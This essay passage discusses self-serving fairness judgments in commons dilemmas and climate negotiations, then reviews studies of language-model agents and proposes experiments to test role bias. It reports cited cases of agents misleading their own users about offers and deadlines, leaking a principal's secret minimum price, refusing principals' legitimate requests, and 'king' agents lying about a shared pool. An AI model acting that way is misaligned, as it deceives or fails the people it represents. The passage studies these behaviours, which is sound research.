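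The agent's instructions would also need to vary. A principal who writes "do not let them take advantage of you" suggests that the other side may try to exploit the agent before that side has said anything, so the agent's suspicion might come from that instruction rather than from a general tendency of the model.

People may also misread AI agents. Buyers in Ert and colleagues' experiment trusted a silent computer more than a person who wrote to them, but the follow-up suggests that the messages mattered more than whether the seller was a person or a computer. An AI agent that argues for its principal is more like the seller who sent messages, so people may be just as suspicious of it, even when its claims are true.

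## Fairness and overuse when parties share a resource unequally

Ruth and Omar can't take any of the client's $100 until they agree, but people who share a fishery can keep fishing while they argue. Conflicting views of fairness can therefore do damage even if nobody rejects an offer.

In a commons dilemma, each user of a shared resource gains by taking more, but all lose if the resource collapses. In their review of experiments on these dilemmas, Kopelman, Weber and Messick use Garrett Hardin's example of herdsmen who share a pasture. Each has a reason to add sheep, but if they all do, they may ruin the pasture.

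The dilemma is symmetric if the users are alike in every relevant way, and asymmetric if they differ in need, history or stake. For example, one fishing crew may have worked the same waters for generations, while another has no other source of income. When users are alike, the obvious fair solution is for everyone to take the same amount, but users who differ can defend several solutions and will usually disagree about which differences should count.

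### Three fishers and a limit of 50 tonnes

Suppose Ana caught 60 tonnes of fish last year, Boris caught 30 and Carla caught 10. Biologists now say the three can catch only 50 tonnes a year in total without shrinking the stock.

An equal split would give each of them about 16.7 tonnes. Equal percentage cuts would halve every catch. A rule based on need might share the fish in proportion to the number of people who depend on each boat. If 10 people depend on Ana's boat, 25 on Boris's and 15 on Carla's, each boat would get one tonne per person.

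| Rule | Ana | Boris | Carla | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50 |
| Equal percentage cuts | 30 | 15 | 5 | 50 |
| Need | 10 | 25 | 15 | 50 |
| Each user's most favourable rule | 30 | 25 | 16.7 | 71.7 |

Dividing the limit in proportion to past use gives the same result as equal percentage cuts if only last year's catches count. Counting ten years of catches could give a different result, so the three could also disagree about how far back to look.

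If each of them claims what their most favourable rule allows, the claims total 71.7 tonnes, 21.7 tonnes (43%) over the limit. None has claimed more than an impartial rule would give them, and each may sincerely believe that theirs is the right rule. Adding another rule to choose from can increase the excess but never reduce it. Without the need rule, for example, Boris would do best under equal amounts, and the claims would be only 13.3 tonnes over the limit.

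Claims chosen in this way will exceed the limit whenever the rules divide the fish differently. Every rule divides exactly 50 tonnes, and nobody gets less under their favourite rule than under any other, so the claims add up to at least 50. They add up to exactly 50 only if all the rules produce the same division, as they would if the three had the same past catches and the same needs.

Suppose the fishery holds 200 tonnes and the fish left after each season increase by a third. A catch of 50 tonnes leaves 150, which grow back to 200, but a catch of 71.7 leaves 128.3, which grow back to only 171.1. If the three keep taking 71.7 tonnes a year, they will start the fifth season with less than 13 tonnes.

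Suppose instead that the three disagree honestly, and each is equally likely to believe in any of the rules, whatever their own position. Their claims could total between 30 and 71.7 tonnes, but the average total would be exactly 50. Self-serving judgments push the total up, because people rarely adopt the rule that gives them least. Honest disagreement could still ruin a particular fishery, since three people whose claims happen to exceed the limit this year will probably hold the same views next year.

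### Judgments and harvests in a simulated fishery

In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness in Asymmetric, Environmental Social Dilemmas*, Wade-Benzoni, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (1996) had participants play the users of a simulated fishery. In some groups all the users were in the same position, and in others their positions differed. Participants judged what would be fair before and after a group discussion, and the researchers recorded how much they chose to harvest.

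Participants in the unequal groups made more self-serving fairness judgments and harvested more than those in the equal groups. People whose judgments were more self-serving also tended to harvest more. The judgments were less self-serving after the discussion.

A desire for more fish would alone lead to overfishing in both equal and unequal groups, so the difference between them suggests that inequality made overfishing worse. It is harder to show that inequality did this by changing what people thought was fair.

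Inequality can increase harvests in other ways. A user with little stake in the fishery's future has less reason to protect it. Users may also find it harder to predict what others will take when their positions differ, and someone who expects the others to overfish may want to take more before the fish are gone. Harvest plans could also shape fairness judgments, rather than the reverse, since people who already plan a large harvest have a reason to call it fair.

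Discussion may have made people more impartial, or it may have led them to adjust their idea of fairness to fit what the group seemed likely to do. The same two explanations could explain the smaller role gap that Thompson and Loewenstein found after salary talks. A change in judgments would help the fishery only if people also took fewer fish.

### Dividing the cost of climate change

Countries that negotiate over greenhouse gas emissions face a similar choice of rules. Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2009), in *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, examined four of them:

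- **Equal emissions per person:** a country with 10% of the world's population may produce 10% of the permitted emissions.
- **Equal percentage cuts:** a country that produces 10% of current emissions may produce 10% of the permitted emissions.
- **Polluter pays:** a country that produces 10% of emissions bears 10% of the cost of reducing them.
- **Ability to pay:** a country with 10% of the world's income bears 10% of the cost.

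Even a single rule can have several versions. The polluter-pays rule, for example, can be based on a country's current emissions or on everything it has emitted since 1860. In the researchers' projections, the first version was the cheapest option for the European Union and the second was among the most expensive.

Lange and colleagues projected what each rule would cost four blocs in 2020. In 2004, they had sent a questionnaire to about 1,500 people involved in climate policy, and 230 took part. Respondents rated how strongly they expected each bloc to support each rule. They then picked the rule they thought was most important to each bloc and said whether material self-interest played an important part in the bloc's position on that rule.

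| Bloc | Cheapest rule for the bloc | Rule that most respondents expected it to support strongly | Respondents who saw self-interest as important |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Polluter pays | Polluter pays (78%) | 63% |
| Developing countries, including China | Equal emissions per person | Ability to pay (66%) | 86% |
| Russia | Equal percentage cuts | Equal percentage cuts (54%) | 89% |
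| United States | Ability to pay | Equal percentage cuts (61%) | 94% |

The cheapest rule had the most perceived support in only two of the four cases. Across all the rules, however, a statistical analysis showed that the more a rule would cost the European Union, Russia or the United States, the less support respondents expected from that bloc. The analysis showed no such link for the developing countries, perhaps because the group was so varied.

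Self-interest was hard to calculate. The ability-to-pay rule was cheapest for the United States only because the researchers assumed that other countries' economies would grow rapidly up to 2020. Based on incomes at the time of the survey, the rule would have cost the United States much more. The low support that respondents expected from the United States for this rule (30%) may therefore reflect its near-term cost rather than its later cost.

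This part of the survey measured beliefs about the blocs' positions, not what respondents themselves thought was fair. Someone who assumes that countries follow their interests could expect Russia to support rules that are cheap for it, whatever its negotiators have said. Respondents were also more likely to expect most blocs to support a rule when it was the respondents' own favourite. And if the blocs did favour rules that were cheap for them, they may have been posturing. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit both unconscious bias and deliberate tactics.

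The survey is better evidence about how people judge each other's motives. Among respondents from the European Union, 97% saw self-interest as important in the developing countries' position, compared with 75% of respondents from developing countries. For the European Union's position, the figures were 52% among its own respondents and 71% among those from developing countries. As in the disputes over race and abortion, people were more likely to see self-interest in a side's position if they were on the opposing side.

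A later survey let delegates combine up to eight rules and weight each one. Delegates from different groups of countries were generally willing to make concessions. People who favour different rules may therefore be less rigid than their countries' official positions suggest.

### The same burden with the countries' names removed

An experiment with students gives more direct evidence about fairness judgments. The participants included 332 American citizens at Carnegie Mellon University and 292 Chinese students at Renmin University. They saw the incomes and expected growth of two parties, one richer and the other growing faster, and moved a slider to show how the two should share the cost of solving a common problem.

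The researchers randomly gave each student one of three versions, all with the same economic figures. In the first, the United States and China had to pay for action on climate change. In the second, "Country A" and "Country B" faced a different environmental problem. In the third, the parties were two neighbouring farmers.

| Share of the cost assigned to China or its counterpart | American students | Chinese students | Gap |
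|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 41.7% | 26.3% | 15.4 points |
| Country A and Country B | 33.9% | 33.6% | 0.3 points |

The two groups agreed almost exactly when they didn't know which countries were involved, but once they knew, each group's average was 7 or 8 points more favourable to its own country. A general cultural difference in how people divide burdens can't explain this, because it should have appeared in both versions. The students had little reason to posture, since they answered anonymously, received a fixed payment and had no influence over real negotiations.

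However, naming the countries changed the students' role and also introduced climate change and everything they knew about each country's past emissions. If American and Chinese students had learned different facts about that history, their judgments could have moved apart without any bias. The experiment is therefore an imperfect test of what the same person would say with the same facts in the other role. More patriotic Americans did give answers more favourable to the United States, as one would expect if national loyalty played a part.

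The researchers also calculated how often a randomly paired American and Chinese student would have compatible judgments, meaning that neither would have to concede anything. Two groups with identical ranges of opinion would be compatible in half of all pairs. The actual figure was about 27% when the countries were named and 48% when they were called "Country A" and "Country B". National identity therefore made conflict much more common, but about half the pairs would have disagreed without it. Many pairs in the Vienna experiment would likewise have disagreed without any bias.

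### Language-model agents with unequal power

Researchers have also run commons dilemmas with language-model agents. Many of these studies build on GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which agents repeatedly harvested a shared resource and could talk between harvests. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups failed to preserve the resource. But all the agents had the same role and rights, so GovSim offers little evidence about how inequality affects them.

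In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gives one agent more power than the others. Four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave in the pool doubles before the next round, up to $120, so together they can take $60 a round without shrinking it. If less than $12 is left, the pool collapses.

An agent that takes $3 earns $1 but also reduces the payoff of all four agents, including itself, by 75 cents each. It gains 25 cents in that round, and the other three lose $2.25 in total. Selfish agents therefore have a reason to take more in any single round, although they will earn less overall if the pool collapses early.

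Borah compared equal agents with groups that had a "boss" or a "king". Each leader chose after seeing what the others had taken. A boss could take up to $30, and a king could take everything left. In the last version, the king also announced the size of the pool at the start of each round and could lie about it. The table shows results for six of the eleven models, with five runs for each.

| Version | Runs that lasted all 12 rounds |
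|---|---|
| Equal agents | 27 of 30 |
| Boss | 14 of 30 |
| King | 7 of 30 |
| King who could misstate the pool | 4 of 30 |

Across all eleven models, the share of runs that lasted to the end fell by 35% with a boss, 73% with a king, and 87% with a king who could lie. Results differed greatly between models. Groups of GPT-4o agents survived every run with an honest king, while groups of GPT-5 agents survived every run with a boss but none with a king. Newer models have since replaced most of these and may behave differently.

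Self-interest alone is a poor explanation for many of the collapses. GPT-4o-mini kings took 96% of what was left, and their groups collapsed after one round with a combined payoff of about $42. Groups of equal GPT-4o-mini agents earned about $1,032, or $258 each, so even a king that received the whole $42 would have earned far less than a member of an equal group. Inability to work out a sustainable harvest doesn't explain these collapses either, because the model got all 50 questions right when Borah tested this separately.

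These agents differed in power, while Ana, Boris and Carla differ in past catches and needs. A king has no obvious fairness argument for taking everything, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when each agent can defend a different impartial rule.

Other simulations come closer to that situation. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) modelled nine farming households along a river, where those upstream have first access to the water. Over 100 simulated years, one version of the model led to near collapse, while another, with expert guidance and a tax on the harm each household caused to others, sustained the whole community. The outcome depends heavily on the rules and on how researchers build the agents.

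In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), agents with unequal amounts of money contributed to a shared fund instead of harvesting from a shared stock. Those with $20 gave about 35% (about $7), those with $50 gave 42% ($21), and those with $80 gave 44% (about $35). The contributions were therefore closer to equal percentages than to equal dollar amounts, but the agents may have chosen them without considering what was fair.

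### What the agents think is fair

Wade-Benzoni and colleagues recorded both what people thought was fair and what they took. The best-known measures for language-model agents cover only what the agents take. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses GovSim, reports survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and overuse. Borah's main measures are similar but also include how much the leader takes.

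Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, gave nine models a "morality score" in two-player dilemmas adapted from GovSim. Average scores ranged from 8% to 76% when the dilemma had a moral context, such as a contract to report earnings honestly. But the score measures how often a model cooperated, which the researchers defined as the moral choice, and not what the model judged to be fair. A model could cooperate without thinking the result was fair, or refuse even though it correctly judged that it should cooperate.

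*Fair Like Us?* (2026) puts models in the position of someone with a personal stake in how resources are divided and compares them with people who face the same cases. This comes closer to testing fairness judgments, but it does not involve repeated harvests from a stock that can collapse.

In Borah's analysis of the agents' written reasoning, human annotators classed 360 samples as concerned either with the group or only with the agent's own payoff. Leaders' reasoning was more often of the second kind, and for GPT-5 kings who could lie about the pool, all of it was. If that reasoning reflects what drove their choices, these kings were being selfish rather than applying a self-serving idea of fairness. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to ask the king what a fair harvest was before it took one, because a king could take 96% of the pool whether or not it believed it deserved that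 much.

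## Whose interests an AI delegate's fairness judgment serves

When Ruth calls $70 a fair share for herself, any bias in that judgment would serve her. An AI agent that says the same on her behalf gets none of the money, so "self-serving" is ambiguous. The agent's judgment could favour Ruth, the company that runs the agent, the company that trained the model, or the model itself.

### Four parties a judgment could favour

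Suppose Ruth wants to buy Omar's used van through an online marketplace. The marketplace gives her a bargaining agent that it built on another company's language model. If the agent favoured one party, the signs would depend on which party it was.

- The user is Ruth. If the agent favours its user, it will name a lower fair price when it represents the buyer than when it represents the seller.
- The marketplace deploys the agent. If it earns a percentage of each sale, it gains from high prices. The sign would be a fair price that changes with the commission, although the van and the user stay the same.
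- The developer trained the model. The sign would be a judgment that moves in the developer's favour when the developer is one of the bargainers, compared with a similar company in its place.
- The model has no use for money, but it might favour agents built on the same model. The sign would be that it accepts more of the other side's claim as fair when it learns that the other agent is a copy.

An agent's user is not always its principal. When an airline deploys an agent to handle refund claims, the passenger types the messages but the agent represents the airline. If the agent favors the airline, it is loyal to its principal at its user's expense.

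### One van and three roles

A researcher could give three fresh copies of a model the same file on the van, including what similar vans have sold for. One copy represents Ruth, one represents Omar and one represents neither. Each names a fair price in private. The researcher then repeats the test with one change at a time. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | For the buyer | For the seller | For neither | Role gap |
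|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | $4,700 | $5,300 | $5,100 | $600 |
| Marketplace earns a share of the price | $4,850 | $5,450 | $5,250 | $600 |
| Seller is the model's developer | $4,950 | $5,550 | $5,350 | $600 |
| Other side's agent is a copy | $4,900 | $5,100 | No other side | $200 |

The $600 gap in the first row shows favour to the principal. The third copy had no client, and its answer of $5,100 suggests that representing the buyer shifted the judgment by $400 and representing the seller by $200. But that answer could also be wrong.

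In the next two rows, the model also favours the marketplace or the developer, but the role gap is still $600. The extra favour raises the price equally in both roles, so it cancels out when the researcher subtracts one price from the other. The researcher can detect it only by comparing these rows with the first.

If each agent favours copies of itself, it moves towards the other side, which shrinks the gap. A researcher who ran only the last version might conclude that the model was nearly impartial, even though two biases were partly cancelling each other out.

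Changing the seller's name can also change the van's value. A van from a large AI company might be worth more because buyers expect it to have had regular maintenance. The researcher could therefore test models from two developers, with each developer as the seller in turn. If each model gives a higher price than the other model does when its own developer is the seller, the companies' reputations can't easily explain the difference.

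### Advocacy and private assessment

If Ruth's agent tells Omar's agent that $4,700 is fair, it may just be doing its job, since Ruth may want it to make the best honest case for a low price. She needs something different when she asks it privately whether to accept Omar's final offer of $5,200.

Suppose the van is worth $5,600 to her. She would gain $400 at Omar's price, but she also dislikes paying more than is fair. As in the earlier formula, she subtracts b times the difference between the actual price and the fair one. If she believes the agent's figure of $4,700, the deal is worth

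400 − 500b,

and she will refuse it if b is more than 0.8. If the agent had told her $5,100, the deal would have been worth 400 − 100b, and she would have refused it only if b were more than 4. With a b of 1, the agent's loyalty costs her a deal that she would have been glad to make.

A buyer who cares only about money can also lose out. If she thinks any reasonable seller would come down to $4,700, she may hold out until Omar sells to someone else. In one version of the motorcycle lawsuit, Babcock and colleagues found that the two sides' forecasts of the award were further apart in pairs that failed to settle. Plaintiffs' forecasts exceeded defendants' by an average of $41,800 in the 10 pairs that did not settle, compared with $6,562 in the 39 that did.

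An agent bargaining for Ruth should pursue her interests, as a lawyer would. If it gave the other side's interests equal weight, it would represent her poorly. But it should still judge accurately what a neutral person would call fair, because she needs that judgment to decide when to settle.

A better version of the objection is that some distortion may be worth accepting if believing a case helps an agent argue it persuasively. However, the evidence for this from debaters was only marginal. Unlike a lawyer, an AI agent can also be copied, so one copy can argue for Ruth while another, which has never represented her, assesses the offers. Ruth might still want a stubborn agent as a tactic, but she can't weigh the risks if its advice has the same bias as its arguments.

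### What experts do for their clients

Human delegates don't reliably distinguish what is fair from what favors their side. Babcock and colleagues cite their earlier research to suggest that experienced trial lawyers and negotiators of teachers' contracts may also have this bias. They doubt that experience would remove it, because a lawyer who keeps getting disappointing awards can blame the judges.

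An expert might still be less biased than the client. *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents* (Ashenfelter and Dahl, 2012) provides some evidence from New Jersey, where police officers and firefighters could not strike. When pay talks failed, each side normally submitted a final offer and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two, so an employer with an unrealistic idea of a fair raise would tend to lose. Ashenfelter and Dahl collected cases from 1978 to 1995 and recorded which sides had hired an outside expert, usually a lawyer.

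| Who hired an expert | Cases won by the employer |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 41% |
| Only the employer | 71% |
| Only the union | 19% |
| Both sides | 45% |

An expert greatly improved a side's chances, but the advantage cancelled out when both sides had one. Each side had a reason to hire an expert whatever the other did, so both paid fees for about the same result as if neither had hired one. By the end of the period, both sides had experts in 82% of cases, up from 31% in the first year.

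It is less clear whether the experts made their clients more realistic. In the first four years, the two final offers were over 40% further apart when the employer had no expert, but from 1982 on, experts made almost no difference to the gap. The New Jersey data had earlier been interpreted as showing that experts moderated their clients' biases, but only early on. The 2012 paper offers other explanations. Employers may not have realised at first that a union's expert would sway the arbitrator, and so offered too little. Experts may also have known more about what the arbitrator would prefer.

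We can't resolve this from the win rates and offers, because nobody recorded what the clients or their experts privately thought was fair. The cases also include only disputes that had already failed to settle, so they can't show whether experts prevent impasse. But if experts did moderate bias or supply information, part of their value came from accurate private assessment, not just advocacy.

### How AI agents treat the people they represent

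Experiments with AI delegates have mostly measured loyalty through prices and conduct. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models and seven games. In some negotiations, both agents had only written instructions, while in others one agent could consult a user, played by another language model, who had to approve the final deal.

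The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. This gain disappeared when the user sent only neutral replies, such as leaving the decision to the agent, so it seems to have come from what users told their agents. Agents with users generally made more aggressive opening offers. But they showed no reliable gain in the two games where agents divided several kinds of item and could both benefit from a good trade. Having a user apparently helped an agent claim more of a fixed amount, but didn't help it find better deals for both sides.

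The agents also misled their own users in 14.3% of games. A language model identified these cases, so the exact rate depends on its judgment. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Another said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. This misconduct was unrelated to how much the agents earned. An agent can therefore win money for its user while misleading them about the talks, and its role as their advocate doesn't excuse that.

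An agent can also be too accommodating to the other side. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of an agent selling a used car. The owner wants $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and has told the agent to keep that minimum secret. When a buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent reveals the $12,000. The buyer then offers $11,500 for an immediate sale, and the agent calls the offer workable and adds that the owner seems keen to sell.

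Li and Shi tested 13 models on cases of this general kind. Nine failed less than 20% of the time. Three failed more than half the time, mostly by refusing their own principal's legitimate requests, and one fell in between. Instructions and further training could reduce leaks or refusals, but improving one tended to worsen the other. (Li works at Pine AI, a company that sells an agent for disputing bills.)

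They attribute the failures to sycophancy, the tendency of models to defer to whoever is speaking to them. If that tendency extends to fairness, an agent for Ruth might raise its idea of a fair price after a long conversation with Omar's agent. The role gap could then shrink or even reverse without the agent being impartial. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes a larger set of 10,298 test cases, which covers bargaining as well as financial and shopping guidance given under outside influence. Such guidance is closer than bargaining to the private assessment Ruth needs.

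Selling agents talk about fairness, but their claims are hard to interpret. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), an agent calls $1.95 a fair price for a bag of rice, although it could accept as little as $1.29. The paper treats this claim as misleading, but it may not be, because a fair price can be higher than the lowest price a seller will accept.

The same study provides better evidence that advocacy can hurt both sides. Training an agent to earn more from bargaining made it a stronger but less honest negotiator. When the researchers trained the buyer and seller together, sellers did better, but the two sides' combined benefit was lower than that of untrained agents. A change in price only moves money from one side to the other, so the most likely explanation is that some worthwhile trades ended in impasse, though views about fairness may not have caused it.

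Users may not notice that their agent is serving them badly. In Anthropic's office marketplace, some employees' agents ran on the company's stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others' on its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. But employees rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices after accounting for sellers' asking prices.

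Thousands of people may use the same model, so its bias can affect far more negotiations than one lawyer's could. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* points out that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers they could not afford to negotiate with individually, so systematic errors spread along with the gains. An unnoticed bias of a few dollars could recur in each of those deals.

### The developer and the copies

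The most direct evidence of models favouring their developers comes from recommendations, not bargaining. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to recommend brands in 42 categories. In the AI assistant category, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other developers' models named it in 15%.

Claude is both Anthropic's product and the model giving the answer, so this could be favouritism towards either the developer or the model itself. Parikh's other results count against a general tendency to favour the developer. Google's models, for example, recommended Google's search engine and its Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did. A model trained to call itself Claude may also produce that name because it is familiar. Recommending an assistant is also very different from deciding what its developer should pay for a van.

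Parikh also cites a finding that language models used as judges favour models of their own lineage, meaning those trained on output from the same or a related model. It is therefore plausible that AI agents favour copies of themselves when bargaining, but the evidence for this is little more than an anecdote. One Anthropic employee told her agent to buy itself a gift, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The seller's agent expressed delight that they would go to "a fellow Claude". Every agent in that market was a Claude model, so there was no way to compare how the agents treated another company's model. Pan and colleagues likewise used the same model on both sides of each negotiation.

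None of these experiments tested whether the price an agent privately calls fair depends on whether it represents the buyer, the seller or neither. None varied the deploying company's commission or made the developer one of the bargainers. They show that agents can fail their principals, but not whether biased fairness judgments are the cause.

Two copies of a model may agree easily just because they reason alike. A test of whether agents favour their copies would therefore have to vary which model is on the other side separately from which model the agent believes is there. If an agent made larger concessions to another company's model when it believed that model was a copy of itself, similar reasoning could not explain the difference.

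## Testing language-model agents for self-serving fairness

Ruth can't forget which side she is on, so we can't find out what she would have called fair in Omar's position. A language model is easier to test because a researcher can give the same file to two fresh copies, tell one that it represents Ruth and the other that it represents Omar, and compare what they call fair.

A full test would combine this role reversal with the method Babcock and colleagues used in the motorcycle lawsuit, where they varied when participants learned their roles. Researchers have run only parts of this test on language models, with mixed results.

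### One file and three roles

The case has to leave room for honest disagreement, or every copy of the model may give the same answer. Suppose that in the file, Ruth worked 70 hours on the $100 project and Omar worked 30, but Omar found the client. Each still gets $20 if they don't agree. The researcher tells some copies that they represent Ruth, others that they represent Omar, and the rest that they represent neither.

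Each copy then privately states how much of the $100 would be fair for Ruth and how much a neutral arbitrator would award her. As in the motorcycle lawsuit, asking both questions separates optimism about the award from judgments of fairness. The researcher can check the predicted awards against the average award from a panel of neutral judges. Finally, copies representing Ruth negotiate with copies representing Omar, and the researcher records the offers and whether they reach a deal.

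Let F₁ be the average fair share for Ruth according to the copies that represent her, F₂ the average according to the copies that represent Omar, and F₀ the average according to the neutral copies. Then

role gap = F₁ − F₂,

distance of Ruth's side from neutral = F₁ − F₀,

distance of Omar's side from neutral = F₀ − F₂.

The two distances add up to the role gap. A distance is positive when the copies favoured the side they represented and negative when they favoured the other side. Applying the same formulas to the forecasts shows whether the role also makes the copies optimistic.

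### When the model learns its role

In the human experiment, some people learned their side before they read the evidence and others afterwards. To reproduce the second condition with a model, a researcher has to make it record a judgment before its role appears in the conversation. Moving "You represent Ruth" to the end of the prompt isn't enough, because a model takes in the whole prompt before it answers.

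The researcher could compare three versions:

- **Role first:** the copy learns its role, reads the file, answers the questions and negotiates.
- **Role last:** the copy reads the file, learns its role, answers the questions and negotiates.
- **Judgment first:** the copy reads the file, answers the questions, learns its role, answers them again and negotiates.

With judgment first, the copies that will represent Ruth and those that will represent Omar have seen identical text when they first answer, so any gap between their first answers is due to chance. The useful gap is the one between their second answers, just before they negotiate. The timing effect is therefore

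role gap with role first − role gap with judgment first.

The figures in this example are invented.

| | Role first | Role last | Judgment first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair share for Ruth, copies representing Ruth | $66 | $65 | $63 |
| Fair share for Ruth, copies representing Omar | $54 | $55 | $60 |
| Fair share for Ruth, neutral copies | $62 | $62 | $62 |
| Role gap | $12 | $10 | $3 |
| Distance of Ruth's side from neutral | $4 | $3 | $1 |
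| Distance of Omar's side from neutral | $8 | $7 | $2 |
| Pairs that failed to agree | 18% | 17% | 10% |

The timing effect is $12 − $3 = $9. In the human experiment, a difference like this could come from reading the evidence with a side in mind or from feeling bound by a neutral figure already written down. The role-last version helps to separate these explanations because most language models process text from beginning to end, so a role at the end can affect the answer but not how they process the facts before it. Moving the role to the end removes only $2 of the gap, while recording a judgment before learning the role removes another $7. The test works less well for models that reason in writing before they answer, because they can go back over the facts once they know their role.

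Detecting an effect on failed deals takes many more runs than detecting a role gap. If answers within each role have a standard deviation of $10, then 100 copies per role give the gap a standard error of about $1.40, so a gap of $12 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But with 100 negotiating pairs in each version, the difference between failure rates of 18% and 10% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Halving that error would take about 400 pairs per version.

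A hundred copies of one model are also not equivalent to a hundred people, because repeating a case mostly shows how consistent the model's answer to that case is. When settings make the model's output deterministic, repetition adds no information, so *Fair Like Us?* measures uncertainty across cases and participants. Testing 50 different cases with 20 copies per role would reveal more about a model's general tendency than having 1,000 copies judge Ruth and Omar's case.

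### False role gaps

A model may have been trained on published papers that give the judge's award in the motorcycle lawsuit and report that plaintiffs and defendants disagreed about what was fair. It could then forecast the award from memory, or imitate the bias it has read about. Changing the names, amounts and setting makes recall less likely. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, proposes testing models on fictional societies of Orins, Belans and Taves, because familiar group names may bring up a conventional political script. "Landlord" and "tenant" could do the same in a negotiation, so the researcher should also try the case with invented labels.

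*Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) reports that models from six families were significantly less likely to classify a sentence as fair if it used "you". If a copy representing Ruth reads "you worked 70 hours" while a neutral copy reads "Ruth worked 70 hours", the pronoun could affect their answers even if the role didn't. The researcher can avoid this by giving every copy the same file in the third person, with one line before or after it saying whom that copy represents. The study also found effects of gender markers, so the researcher should swap Ruth's and Omar's names in half the runs.

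The order of the facts can greatly affect a model's judgment. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), eight models judging legal disputes had a significant bias related to the order in which the parties appeared. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest way to divide six items, and it gave the same division 99 times out of 100. When they reordered the items, it gave that division only 7 times. Half the copies in each role should therefore read Ruth's side first, and the other half Omar's.

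Who makes the opening offer also matters. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that language-model agents could work out what the other side valued, but their final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. If Ruth's agent always went first, an advantage from opening could be mistaken for the effect of a fairness judgment.

In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had each model play both sides and both starting positions, then averaged the results. This made comparisons between models fair by cancelling any advantage from opening or from wording that favoured the landlord over the tenant. But averaging over the two sides would also cancel any difference between a model's results in the two roles. A test for self-serving bias should average over names, fact order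 and opening offers, but keep the results for each role separate.

### What counts as neutral

A copy of the model that represents nobody may still favour a particular principle. Chaki and colleagues suggest that an agent with no assigned ethical view in their hospital debates may have leaned towards helping the worst-off. The neutral figure of $62 in the example is the model's answer when it has no side, and an impartial person could disagree with it. A panel of people could provide a second baseline.

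Another option comes from Rawls, who imagined people choosing the principles of society without knowing what position they would occupy. Neuman proposes a version for models, which involves telling the model that it does not know its position. This can favour equal division, although it seems well suited to removing the influence of a role. If a copy has an even chance of being Ruth or Omar, every division of the $100 gives it $50 on average. A risk-averse copy would choose $50 each, however much work each partner did, so the chosen division depends partly on the copy's attitude to risk. Telling the model to judge as an outsider avoids this problem.

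### Bias or obedience

A copy representing Ruth may answer even the private question as her advocate, and this is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) examines a related problem in legal summaries, where a model acting as defence attorney might select the facts that help its side. Lawyers are supposed to take sides, so such a summary could be what the user asked for.

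In one control, the researcher tells each copy that its principal will use its estimate to decide whether to accept a final offer, and that an estimate that is too high or too low could cost the principal money. A copy that serves Ruth well then has to be accurate, so if the gap remains, obedience is a less convincing explanation for it.

The researcher can also vary the role. One group of copies could be told "Get Ruth as much as you can," which directs them to pursue her interests, and another "You represent Ruth," which is less specific. A third group could keep Ruth's records without acting for her. If the record keepers showed the same gap as the representatives, association with Ruth would be enough to shift the judgment. If the gap appeared only after an instruction to get as much as possible, it would look more like advocacy.

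Telling agents what attitude to take doesn't always have a strong effect. Yadav and colleagues found that agents told to be greedy, fair or selfless usually bargained accordingly. In *Fair Like Us?*, however, prompts meant to make models generous or selfish did not consistently raise or lower how often they found a share acceptable. Researchers therefore can't assume that obedience to the prompt explains all gaps between roles, or none of them.

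The copies could also summarise the file before judging it. If those representing Ruth leave out the fact that Omar found the client, the role has affected which facts they select. If both sides keep the same facts and still name different shares, the role has probably affected how they weigh those facts or how they answer. This would resemble Thompson and Loewenstein's memory test, except that the copies can still see the file, so an omission wouldn't mean they had forgotten anything.

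### Fair divisions when the model is a beneficiary

Hosseini and Khanna came close to measuring a role gap. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024, to find the fairest division of several items among people who valued them differently. The model was an outsider in some versions and one of the people receiving items in others. They asked each model 100 times per version.

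In one case, three people had to share four items. One division gave each of them a payoff of 45. Another gave them 48, 60 and 52, with nobody preferring anyone else's items and the worst-off person doing as well as possible. A third gave them 48, 20 and 97, the largest total. The table shows the three people's payoffs, in order, under each model's most common answer.

| Model | As an outsider | As the second person | As the third person |
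|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48, 60, 52 | 48, 20, 97 | 49, 60, 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48, 60, 52 | 49, 40, 54 | 49, 40, 54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48, 40, 52 | 49, 40, 54 | 48, 20, 97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48, 20, 97 | 48, 20, 97 | 49, 20, 97 |

(The differences of one or two points arise because the researchers slightly changed how much each item was worth in the versions where the model had a stake.)

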